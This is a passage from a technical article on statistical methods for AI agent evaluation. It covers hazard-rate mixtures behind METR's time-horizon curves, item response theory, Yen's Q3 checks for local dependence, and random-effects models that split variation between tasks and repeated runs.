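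The choice between these two curves hardly matters, however, for whether the hazard rises or falls. The log-logistic hazard is $\beta(1-S(t))/t$, which falls throughout if $\beta$ is at most 1, so in the table the pooled hazard falls under both curves. The dispute is about whether the hazard also falls within a task.

### How constant hazards produce a declining one

Zhao argues that the pooled curve can't support Ord's conclusion. The first step is a proof that every log-logistic curve with a slope of at most 1 is a mixture of constant hazards. The proof is easiest to follow when the slope is exactly 1. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, and that $\lambda$ varies between tasks with density $he^{-h\lambda}$. The average of the tasks' success curves is then

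$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h e^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h},$$

which is METR's curve with $\beta = 1$ and a 50% horizon of $h$.

The spread of difficulty this requires isn't extreme. If the horizon is two hours, the median task has a half-life of two hours, a quarter of tasks have half-lives below one hour, and a quarter above 4.8 hours. The pooled hazard, $1/(h+t)$, starts at 0.5 per hour and falls to 0.25 at two hours and 0.125 at six hours, although no task becomes safer as the agent works on it. It falls because runs on the riskier tasks tend to fail first and leave the average, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks.

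For slopes below 1, the mixture has no such simple formula, and Zhao relies on a classical theorem by Bernstein. Under this theorem, a curve that declines from 1 to 0 is a mixture of exponentials exactly when its successive derivatives alternate in sign, meaning that the curve always falls, its fall always slows, and so on. The function $1/(1+u)$ has this property. Replacing $u$ with $(t/h)^{\beta}$ preserves it if $\beta$ is at most 1.

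The same argument applies to Weibull curves with $\kappa$ of at most 1. All of Hamilton's estimates are in that range, so they could arise if every task had a constant hazard and tasks differed only in difficulty. Zhao also simulated such tasks, and a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a $\kappa$ of 0.53, lower than the values for the leading agents. Ord had already given this explanation in a footnote, and the later fits couldn't rule it out.

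### The slope as a lower limit

Zhao's second result extends this to hazards that change during a task. It uses the frailty model introduced earlier, with a Weibull shape $k$ shared by all tasks. The chance of completing task $i$, which has length $t_i$ and frailty $Z_i$, is

$$p_i = e^{-Z_i (t_i/s)^k}.$$

Here $k$ describes what happens within a task, while $\kappa$ and $\beta$ describe the pooled curve. Zhao proves that this model can produce a log-logistic curve with slope $\beta$ if and only if $k \ge \beta$.

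To see why, imagine measuring time on a clock that shows $u = (t/s)^k$ instead of minutes. On that clock, task $i$ has a constant hazard of $Z_i$, whatever the value of $k$. The pooled curve becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + c\,u^{\beta/k}}, \qquad c = (s/h)^{\beta},$$

which is another log-logistic curve, now with a slope of $\beta/k$. The question is then whether constant hazards can produce this curve, and the first result provides the answer. If $\beta/k$ is at most 1, they can. If it is greater than 1, they can't, because the hazard of such a curve starts at zero and rises, while the hazard of a mixture of constant hazards never rises.

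Differences between tasks flatten the pooled curve and never steepen it, so the pooled slope sets a lower limit on the shape within tasks but no upper limit. For a Weibull curve with pooled slope $\kappa$ and within-task shape $k$, the limit is $k \ge \kappa$. A pooled slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with $k$ = 0.8, 1 or 2, but not 0.5. An agent with $\kappa = 0.6$ could have a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a task, as long as it does not fall more steeply than the pooled hazard.

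A larger $k$ requires the tasks to differ more. If $k = \beta$, the agent's success probabilities on tasks at its 50% horizon are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As $k$ increases, they bunch towards 0 and 1, until the agent either always or never completes each task. Zhao estimates $k$ from repeated runs of the same tasks, which reveal this bunching.

Reliability engineers have studied a similar reversal. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) give an example in which 70% of units wear out, with a Weibull shape of 1.5, and the other 30% fail at a low constant rate. The pooled failure rate begins to fall when about half of the units that wear out are still working. A pooled rate can fall even when most units have a failure rate that grows exponentially. Gurland and Sethuraman warn that engineers who pool data from different sources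 to get a larger sample may conclude the opposite of what is true for most of their units.

The argument depends on METR's curve being an average over tasks, not the curve of a typical task. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss at first assumed it was the curve of a typical task. A respondent from METR's side pointed out that the fit near one hour uses every run of every task of about that length, which makes the curve closer to an average. Moss withdrew the claim, though he doubted that METR's curve matched the average exactly. The respondent added that a curve for typical tasks would be steeper, which agrees with Zhao's result.

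### What a steep curve can rule out

Under the log-logistic formula, the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$, so the slope $\beta$ is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. This check stops being informative at about the four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons in METR's original study. For Claude Opus 4.6, Zhao's estimated slope of about 0.61 implies a ratio of only a tenth, so its curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise.

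A slope above 1 is more informative. Within the frailty model, it implies that $k$ is above 1, so the hazard must rise during a task. Zhao shows that even without assuming a Weibull shape, a slope above 1 rules out a hazard that never rises. In the older of METR's two data releases, the estimated slope is above 1 for 15 of 32 agents, including o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). In the newer release, it is above 1 for only one of 20, Gemini 3 Pro, and barely so, while the estimates for o3 and GPT-5 drop to 0.90 and 0.79. Zhao doesn't give confidence intervals for the slopes, and an estimate that falls below 1 when the task suite changes is weak evidence of a rising hazard.

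The threshold also depends on the formula. An exponential curve has a constant hazard, but its ratio is 0.32, which is above 0.25. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is 0.28 of its 50% horizon. A log-logistic curve through those two points has a slope of 1.09, which would mean that the hazard rises. A Weibull curve through the same points has a $\kappa$ of 0.89, which is compatible with a constant hazard. Barry's comparison gives no reason to prefer either formula, so a ratio between 0.25 and 0.32 doesn't establish whether the hazard rises.

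Both formulas may be slightly wrong. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's model with a flexible curve shared by all agents, and the curve predicted unseen task families better on all 12 of their scores. The relationship between human time and difficulty was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The failures on very short tasks mentioned earlier and errors in the human times can also make the estimated slope too low. An estimated slope below 1 is therefore weak evidence that the true slope is below 1.

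A further condition of Zhao's frailty model is that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. If METR's longer tasks were harder per minute from the first step, success could fall steeply with length even if the hazard never rose during a run. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but proportional to the task's length, so that a two-hour task is twice as risky per minute as a one-hour task. The pooled curve is then a Weibull with $\kappa = 2$, and anyone who read it as a single process would wrongly conclude that agents deteriorate as they work.

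### The prefix assumption

That example violates the prefix assumption, which is that the first hour of a two-hour task is as risky as a whole one-hour task of the same frailty. Ord relied on a similar idea when he asked whether a 16-hour task is just two 8-hour tasks in a row.

The assumption can also fail in the direction that produces a declining curve. Suppose long tasks contain more routine work and so have a lower hazard per minute. Each task's hazard is constant throughout and proportional to $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the task's length, and all tasks of the same length are equally hard. The success curve is then a Weibull with $\kappa = 0.6$, the value around which Ord found the agents clustered. That value can therefore arise without a hazard that changes during a task or differences between tasks of the same length.

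METR's data can't be used to test the prefix assumption because each task appears at only one length. For example, the data-conversion script takes a person 56 minutes and speeding up a trading program takes eight hours, but neither task has a version at the other's length. Running each task more times wouldn't show how its success rate would change if METR cut it short or extended it.

The curve seems to partly reflect which tasks METR chose. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between tasks shorter and longer than one minute. The shorter ones are single questions from one set of tasks, while most of the longer ones come from another set in which the agent has to work in a computer environment. This difference seems a more plausible explanation for the jump than a sudden risk of failure in the first minute of every task. Similarly, the flat stretch found by Nguyen and Fithian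 seems more likely to mean that the suite's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks happen to be about equally hard for AI. If it reflected the hazard within a task, agents would be almost free of risk from the second minute to the thirtieth and then become vulnerable again.

Human time is also an uneven measure of work. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A minute of a short task therefore contains less of the actual work than a minute of a long one. Zhao points out that without the prefix assumption, $k$ only describes how quickly a task's chance of failure grows with human time. A value above 1 might then mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time, even if the agent's reliability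 is steady throughout each run.

### Why the human curve is flatter

People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than agents' do. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. Ord calculated that with a constant hazard they would succeed only about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. If a person with $\kappa = 0.37$ and an agent with $\kappa = 0.6$ both had a two-hour horizon, the person would complete 22% of 16-hour tasks and the agent 9%. The agent would do better on 15-minute tasks, completing 82% of them while the person completed 73%.

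Ord suggested in 2025 that the human curve might be flatter than the agents' curves because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. He also suggested that it might be flatter because it combines people of different abilities. Each agent's curve averages over tasks only, but the human curve averages over both tasks and people, and this second source of variation flattens it further.

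Differences between people could account for the whole gap between the human and agent curves. Suppose the true shape parameter $\kappa$ is 1, and differences between tasks reduce it to 0.6, roughly as in the agents' curves. If differences between people reduced it by the same proportion again, it would fall to $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, almost exactly the human figure. The two reductions multiply in this way if ability and difficulty have suitable distributions. This calculation shows only that differences between people could explain the gap. Testing whether they do would require following the same people across many tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to each person.

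METR's human curve gives further reason for caution because different groups of people attempted the short and long tasks. According to Kwa and colleagues, METR employees attempted the shortest tasks and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, while outside contractors attempted the longer ones and succeeded in 286 of 558. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a particular task, so the chance of success also depended on how well the person's skills matched the task.

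Payment probably also affected the results. The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding, so they could gain by guessing quickly or by giving up early to move on to a more promising task. Kwa and colleagues consider the human horizon of about 1.5 hours artificially low for this reason, and caution that it isn't directly comparable with the agents' horizons. If people gave up more readily on long tasks, their curve would be steeper than their ability alone would make it. But the eight-hour research tasks may have had the opposite effect, because METR set their pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on them. A fair share of full-length attempts would therefore pass almost by definition.

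Even if the figure of 0.37 is accurate, given Zhao's result it implies only that the shape within a task is at least 0.37 for people. The agents' figures imply a shape of at least 0.6 to 0.9. People and agents could therefore have the same shape within tasks, or the human hazard could rise more steeply than the agents'.

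## Item response theory: estimating difficulty from many agents

METR's logistic curve uses human time as its only measure of difficulty, so two tasks that each take humans an hour count as equally hard. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each task's difficulty from the agents' results. It needs many agents to attempt the same tasks, just as an exam board needs many students' answers to learn which questions are hard.

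### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest version is the Rasch model of 1960. It gives agent $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and task $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

$$\Pr(Y_{ji}=1) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i).$$

Here $Y_{ji}$ is 1 for a pass, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from METR's formula. The unit of ability and difficulty is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one logit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two logits higher.

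The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_i$ for each task:

$$\Pr(Y_{ji}=1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big).$$

If the discrimination is 3, an agent whose ability is one logit above the task's difficulty has a 95% chance of success, so the task sharply separates strong agents from weak ones. If it is 0.5, the same agent has only a 62% chance, and the outcome is uncertain over a wide range of abilities.

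*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* points out that METR's formula is almost a two-parameter model. Ability is $\ln h$ and difficulty is $\ln t$, but the slope varies by agent instead of by task, and a task's length alone determines its difficulty.

Abilities and difficulties affect the predictions only through their differences. Adding 5 to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale if the discriminations shrink to match. Analysts therefore fix the scale's origin and unit by convention, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*.

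### What agreement between agents reveals

Suppose two agents each try 100 one-hour tasks once, and each passes 50. If the tasks are equally hard and the agents' luck is independent, both agents will pass the same 25 or so tasks. If the difficulties instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two logits, the overlap will be about 35 tasks. One agent's results can't distinguish these cases, since it passes 50 tasks either way. With more agents, we can also tell which tasks are hard. A one-hour task that 18 of 20 agents fail is probably harder than one that only 5 fail.

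Not every agent has to try every task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted a Rasch model to 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, using only the agent-task pairs that someone had run. A raw success rate would make a task look hard if mainly weak agents had tried it. The model corrects for this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

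Task length still predicts a good deal of the fitted difficulty. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to METR's original 170 tasks and several other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. The remaining 19% leaves substantial room for other influences. The human times run from seconds to hours, and if their logarithms are spread evenly over that range, human time predicted from difficulty would typically be off by a factor of three or four.

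Liu and colleagues reduced each agent's repeated runs of a task to one outcome, which they counted as a success if at least half of the runs passed. This simplifies the fit but discards the variation between runs that would help to separate a hard task from an unlucky attempt.

### Local independence

Item response models assume that once we know an agent's ability, its result on one task doesn't help to predict its result on another:

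$$\Pr(Y_{j1}=y_1,\dots,Y_{jI}=y_I \mid \theta_j) = \prod_{i=1}^{I}\Pr(Y_{ji}=y_i \mid \theta_j).$$

Psychologists call this assumption *local independence*. It concerns agents of the same ability. Results on two tasks can still be strongly correlated across all agents, because able agents tend to pass both.

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, describe two ways in which local independence fails. One is that an answer may constrain another. For example, a person who can walk several miles can also walk one. In a similar case, Liu and colleagues made three tasks from each of 38 machine-learning competitions: submit a valid entry, beat the median and win a medal. An agent that wins a medal has submitted a valid entry by definition, so the three results aren't independent evidence.

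Local independence also fails when a group of tasks requires an extra skill, such as knowledge of a particular programming tool.

The agents' results can also depend on one another. Takayama and Shimizu warn that related language models may not count as independent respondents, and that querying one model repeatedly doesn't add independent respondents. Ten agents built on closely related models may all fail a task because of a gap in their shared training data. The fit would then give a precise estimate of the task's difficulty for those agents, but that estimate might be quite wrong for others.

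### How unmodelled difficulty flattens a curve

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon $h$ of two hours, and its log-odds of passing task $i$, which has length $t_i$, are $\ln h - \ln t_i - \varepsilon_i$. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the difficulty that length doesn't predict, and it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. On tasks of average difficulty for their length, the slope is 1 and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

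A curve fitted to length alone averages over the residuals. At 30 minutes, the agent passes an average task 80% of the time, a task two logits easier 97% of the time, and a task two logits harder 35% of the time. The harder task's pass rate is 45 percentage points below 80%, while the easier task's is only 17 points above, so the average falls below 80%. At two hours, the 50% horizon, the differences cancel, so the horizon doesn't move.

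For a normal spread with standard deviation $s$, the usual approximation is

$$E[\sigma(x-\varepsilon)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,s^2}}\right).$$

With $s = 2$, the divisor is 1.54, so the observed slope is about 0.65 times the true slope. The 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to about 14 (an exact calculation gives 13), even though the agent's reliability on any given task hasn't changed.

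Errors in the human times flatten the curve in the same way. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March note, Barry tried to remove this effect by adding further random error to the task lengths, recording how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this raised the 80% horizon by 9% and cut the 50% horizon by 36%, which together imply a slope of about 0.77 instead of 0.6. The correction is very uncertain, since doubling the error sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

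### Moss's reanalysis and the 80% horizon

In February 2026, Moss refitted METR's data with a two-parameter model in which length predicts difficulty imperfectly:

$$b_i = \alpha + \gamma \ln t_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, s^2).$$

The estimate of $s$ was 1.51, which Moss converted into human time. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is about as hard as one 23 times as long. A 56-minute task could therefore be as hard for an agent as a typical task that takes humans more than four hours, or occasionally about 21 hours.

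Moss then distinguished two kinds of 80% horizon. The *typical* horizon is the length at which an agent passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it passes a randomly chosen task 80% of the time. The marginal horizon is shorter for the reason given above, and it matters more to someone who doesn't know in advance which tasks will be hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the typical horizon at 21.1 minutes and the marginal one at 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was 15 minutes, so Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons by roughly an order of magnitude.

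Thomas Kwa and Barry, who work on METR's estimates, replied in the post's comments. Kwa repeated the earlier point that METR's curve is close to an average over tasks, so its 80% horizon is already closer to the marginal one. Moss still doubted that a model could capture the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over the residuals. Barry answered that when a model has no residuals, fitting it to the data flattens its curve.

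Barry's argument seems right, and his March note contains a way to check it. One of his fits that assume no formula, a local regression, gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes before any correction for errors in the human times. METR's logistic fit gives 70 minutes.

Barry also suggested that Moss's marginal horizon was so short because Moss used a single spread for all tasks, including those whose human time was only an expert's guess. Errors in those guesses look like differences in difficulty. Barry's Bayesian model treats tasks with guessed and measured times separately and defines the horizon on the measured tasks only. It gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents.

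His later noise estimates suggest that this explains part of the spread. For a task with an estimated time, the error would account for a little under half of the variance that Moss found, and for a task with two successful timed attempts, about an eighth.

Moss replied that the short marginal horizon is correct if the recorded human times are accurate, but that otherwise the model has to include their errors. He expected this to narrow the gap between the two horizons, but the public table he used has only one time per task. Korenblit, a data science student, later found individual human attempts in METR's repository and added a layer for these errors to the model. Assuming larger errors in the expert estimates made little difference to that fit.

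The spread of difficulty can't explain the whole gap between Moss's two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which differ by a factor of 26. If every task had the same discrimination, a normal spread with a factor of 4.7 per standard deviation would shorten the 80% horizon by at most a factor of about 3.7. Variation in discrimination may explain the rest, because agents fail low-discrimination tasks fairly often even when those tasks are far below their ability. The 0.8-minute horizon is therefore much less certain than the finding that tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty.

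### Treating steps as the items

Even a perfect estimate of every task's difficulty wouldn't show whether an agent's other failures come from bad plans or from a changing hazard. To tell these apart, we can treat the steps or checkpoints within a task as the items. Suppose step $s$ comes at position $n$ in run $r$ of agent $j$. A suitable model for its log-odds of success is

$$\theta_j - b_s + u_r - \delta(n-1).$$

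The model has a separate term for each cause. Hard tasks contain steps with a high difficulty $b_s$. The run effect $u_r$ raises or lowers the chance of success on every step of a run, as a good or bad plan would. The position effect $\delta$ is positive if the agent becomes less reliable as it works and negative if it becomes more reliable.

The three processes in the earlier worked example show the difference. Step reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 correspond to 4.6 and 2.2 logits, or 1.2 logits on either side of 3.4. In process A, this 1.2-logit deviation is part of $b_s$ and stays the same in every run of the task. In process B, it is part of $u_r$ and varies between runs. In process C, neither $b_s$ nor $u_r$ varies, but the log-odds rise from 2.8 at step 1 to 3.8 at step 20.

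The run effect comes from research on exams. Several questions often refer to one reading passage, and a student who misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Psychologists call these groups of questions *testlets*. *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets* (Bradlow, Wainer and Wang, 1999) adds a random effect that all of a student's answers within one testlet share, and applies the model to data from the SAT, an American college admission test.

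They warn that a model without this effect overstates how precisely the test measures ability, so a computerised test that stops at a set precision may stop too early. Such a model would overstate precision for agents too. If every pair of checkpoints in a run has a correlation of 0.1, then 20 checkpoints carry about as much information about the agent's ability as 7 independent ones. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* adds that ignoring testlets biases the estimated difficulties and discriminations.

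A student usually reads each passage once, so the testlet effect combines lasting knowledge of the topic with luck on the day. Running an agent once per task leaves the same ambiguity. If the agent does badly on all the steps, it may have happened to choose a bad plan on that run, or it may be poorly suited to the task. A second run would help distinguish the two, as it did with processes A and B.

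Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke point out in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* that the testlet model also needs enough items in each testlet and enough respondents, and that its usual form allows only positive dependence. That form couldn't represent an agent that spends so long checking the early steps that it has to rush the later ones.

### Checking the residuals with Yen's Q3

A common test for leftover dependence is Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The first step is to fit a model that assumes local independence. The residual for each response is the result minus the model's prediction,

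$$d_{ri} = X_{ri} - E[X_{ri}\mid\hat\theta],$$

and Q3 for two items is the correlation between their residuals across respondents. For steps, the natural unit is the run. If plans vary, the same runs will tend to do worse than predicted on both steps, so Q3 will be positive. If the steps differ only in difficulty and position, it should be close to zero.

The correlation between steps can be small even when the effect on success is large. In process B, the covariance between two steps is $0.045^2 = 0.002$ and the variance of each is 0.052, so the correlation is only 0.04. Yet this dependence raises success on 20-step tasks from 32% to 47%.

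Many analysts flag only correlations above 0.2, so they would miss it. Christensen and colleagues found other published cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7, with little evidence for any of them. In their simulations of data with no dependence, the largest Q3 varied with the number of items and respondents. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model to find a suitable cut-off for each study.

Q3 also tends to be slightly negative when there is no dependence, because the analyst estimates ability from the same responses. According to Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, a manual page for Rasch software, Yen suggested adding $1/(L-1)$ to Q3 for a test of $L$ items. With 20 steps, this correction is about 0.05, larger than the correlation in process B.

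Christensen and colleagues prefer to subtract the average Q3 of all pairs. This works well if only a few pairs are dependent, but a bad plan affects every pair of steps in a run. If the data cover a single task, subtracting the average would remove the effect we are looking for. Giving each run its own ability would also hide this effect, because a bad plan would lower the run's estimated ability. A better approach is to estimate each agent's ability from many tasks, then compare pairs of steps from the same run with pairs from different tasks.

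A positive Q3 doesn't establish that a bad plan caused it, because an early error may instead have spoiled the input for the next step. That case is closer to the example of walking one mile and several. Comparing pairs of steps can help distinguish the two causes. A bad plan should raise the correlations between all the steps, while errors that cause further errors should raise them most between neighbouring steps. Neither pattern can appear if scoring stops at the first failure, because every step recorded before it is a success.

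### Why the order of the steps has to vary

Q3 doesn't help separate difficulty from position. If step $s$ always comes at position $s$, the model contains only the sum $b_s + \delta(s-1)$. We can lower $\delta$ by any amount $c$, add $c(s-1)$ to each difficulty, and get the same predictions. The origin of the ability scale is similarly arbitrary and can be set by convention, but we can't set $\delta$ that way because its value is what we want to know.

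Suppose an agent always does step X before step Y and succeeds at 95% of the Xs and 90% of the Ys. Y may be harder, or the agent may be less reliable at whichever step comes second. More runs in the same order can't tell us which, because both explanations fit the results perfectly. We can find out by having the agent do Y first. If Y is harder, the success rates should stay the same, but if the agent is less reliable at the second step, they should swap to 90% for X and 95% for Y.

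Data from more agents helps only partly. If two agents do the steps in the same order and each step is equally hard for both, we can estimate the difference between their position effects. We could learn that one agent deteriorates faster than the other, but not whether either deteriorates at all.

Many steps have a fixed order. For example, an agent can't test a program before writing it. The same kind of step may still appear early in one task and late in another, which helps if its difficulty is the same in both. Orders that the agent chooses are less useful, because it may put off the steps it finds hard. Assigning the order at random avoids this problem.

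### What a fitted difficulty can hide

A task's fitted difficulty is estimated from which agents passed it, so it reflects anything that made agents fail. For example, a tool missing from the test environment would raise it. Krsteski and Meyer note that infeasible tasks, strict graders, familiarity and noise may also contribute. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The auditors found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of these tasks.

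One of the tasks the audit flagged had a description that left out necessary information. Agents passed it only 9% of the time, and its fitted difficulty was in the top tenth of the benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor, which uses information available before any run, rated its difficulty as about average. A gap like this is a reason to inspect the task but doesn't prove a fault, because the predictions have a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the fitted difficulties.

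Broken tasks matter most at high reliability. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that if faulty tasks cap scores on a benchmark at 98%, every agent's 99% horizon will appear to be zero. In a Rasch model, a task that no agent passes has no finite best-fitting difficulty, so its estimate depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of one cybersecurity benchmark for this reason. Omitting them avoids unreliable estimates but understates how much difficulty varies across the full set.

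It is also difficult to find out what makes a sound task hard. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an attempt in which GPT-5.4 worked inside METR's task environments and graded features of each task. Simple, measurable properties poorly described where agents are strong.

Giving each task a single difficulty also assumes that the task is equally hard for every agent, apart from differences in general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be an exception. On four public machine-learning research tasks, it passed between 86% and 100% of its runs, while Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50%. Removing all the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7, but changed most other agents' horizons by no more than 10%. METR suggests that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation, which these tasks reward.

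A model with one shared difficulty would treat some of that advantage as general ability and the rest as luck. With only one run per agent-task pair, a lasting strength or weakness looks the same as luck. Repeated runs can separate the two, and Nguyen and Fithian's random-effects model uses the repeated runs in METR's data.

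## Random-effects models: splitting variation between tasks and runs

A Rasch model gives every task its own difficulty. A random-effects model instead treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution and estimates their spread. It can do this at several levels, such as task families, tasks and runs. Statisticians call the variance at each level a *variance component*. Comparing the components shows how much of the variation in an agent's results persists when it repeats a task.

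### Four sources of variation

Take run $r$ of agent $j$ on task $i$, which belongs to family $F$ and has length $t_i$. A random-effects model for its log-odds of success is

$$\alpha_j - g(t_i) - \xi_F - \varepsilon_i + v_{ij} + u_{ijr}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the agent's ability and $g(t_i)$ is the average difficulty of tasks of that length. The other four terms each have mean zero and their own variance. The family effect $\xi_F$ makes a whole family of tasks, such as data conversion, harder or easier than their length suggests, and $\varepsilon_i$ does the same for a single task. The pair effect $v_{ij}$ is an agent's lasting strength or weakness on one task, such as Claude Opus 4.6's advantage on optimisation tasks. The run effect $u_{ijr}$ is specific to one run and would include the effect of a good or bad plan.

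Without repeated runs, an analyst can't separate the pair effect from the run effect. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, had this problem with 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They treated the language model and the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, as separate factors. Few combinations of task, language model and scaffold appeared more than once, so they had to merge the effect of each combination with the noise of a single run. They set the variance of the merged term to $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, the variance the logistic formula implies for any single pass or fail.

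The run component also absorbs whatever the experimenters left uncontrolled, including inconsistent grading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in the average score on one safety benchmark to the choice of language model used as judge. If a judge gives identical answers different grades, the agent will look inconsistent.

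### Estimating agreement from pairs of runs

For a single agent, the family, task and pair effects all combine into $p_i$, its chance of success on task $i$. If $\mu$ is the average of these chances, the variance of one outcome is $\mu(1-\mu)$, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)].$$

The first part comes from differences between tasks and the second from luck between runs of the same task. The intraclass correlation, introduced earlier as the correlation between two runs of one task, is the first part's share of the total:

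$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{\text{pass}^2-\mu^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

We can't use the variance of the observed pass rates as $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that observed rates differ even between tasks with identical chances of success. With $n$ runs per task, luck adds $E[p(1-p)]/n$ to the variance of the observed rates. For example, if an agent had exactly a 50% chance on every task and tried each one eight times, it would succeed at most twice or at least six times on 29% of them.

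Counting pairs of runs avoids this. Suppose a task has $y$ successes in $n$ runs. Of its $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of runs, $y(y-1)/2$ consist of two successes, so the share of successful pairs is

$$\frac{y(y-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If runs are independent given the task, both runs in a pair succeed with probability $p_i^2$, so this estimate is unbiased for each task, and its average over tasks is an unbiased estimate of pass^2. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^r and the general estimator $\binom{y}{r}/\binom{n}{r}$.

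*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that squaring the observed pass rate overestimates, on average, the square of the true pass rate. For example, if a task has a 50% chance of success, the squared pass rate from two runs averages 0.375, while the true value is 0.25.

The table applies the pair estimator to three imaginary agents. Each tries four tasks eight times and succeeds in half of its runs.

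| Successes on the four tasks | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two runs both succeed (pass^2) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| At least one of two succeeds | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0.57 | −0.14 |

For the second agent, the four shares of successful pairs are 56/56, 30/56, 2/56 and 0. They average 0.393, so the intraclass correlation is $(0.393-0.25)/0.25 = 0.57$.

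The first agent can do two of the tasks and can't do the other two, so retrying doesn't help. The third has an even chance of success on every task, and a second try raises its success rate from 50% to 79%. The second agent is in between, with results that never change on two tasks but vary on the other two.

Four tasks are far too few for a precise estimate. We got 0.57 by treating the 50% average as known. If we instead treat the four tasks as a sample from a larger set and correct for the uncertainty in their average, the estimate rises to 0.65.

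The third agent's correlation is negative because its results are more even than chance would make them. For each successful run, only three of the other seven runs of that task succeeded, or 43%. Independent runs with a 50% chance of success would split 4–4 on all four tasks less than 1% of the time. In real data, this pattern would be a reason to look for something that kept the results even. Zhao shows that differences between runs can do this when they follow a fixed schedule. For example, if four of the eight runs of each task had a working network connection and always succeeded, and the other four had none and always failed, each task would have exactly four successes.

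### The beta-binomial model

A pass^2 estimate summarises the spread of $p_i$ in one number. To predict longer series of runs, we need to assume a shape for the whole distribution. The beta-binomial model uses a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\varphi,\ (1-\mu)\varphi\big), \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. With an average of 50%, a $\rho$ of 1/3 spreads the tasks' chances evenly between 0 and 1. A smaller $\rho$ gathers them around 50%, and a larger one pushes them towards 0 and 1. The chance that $r$ runs of a task all succeed is

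$$\text{pass}^r = \prod_{m=0}^{r-1}\frac{\mu\varphi+m}{\varphi+m}.$$

GPT-5's results near its horizon, described in the first section, gave an intraclass correlation of about 2/3. With that correlation and an average success rate of 50%, the beta-binomial model predicts that eight runs will all succeed on 29% of tasks, all fail on another 29%, and give mixed results on the remaining 42%. METR found about a third of tasks in each group, so the model is roughly right but predicts slightly too many mixed results.

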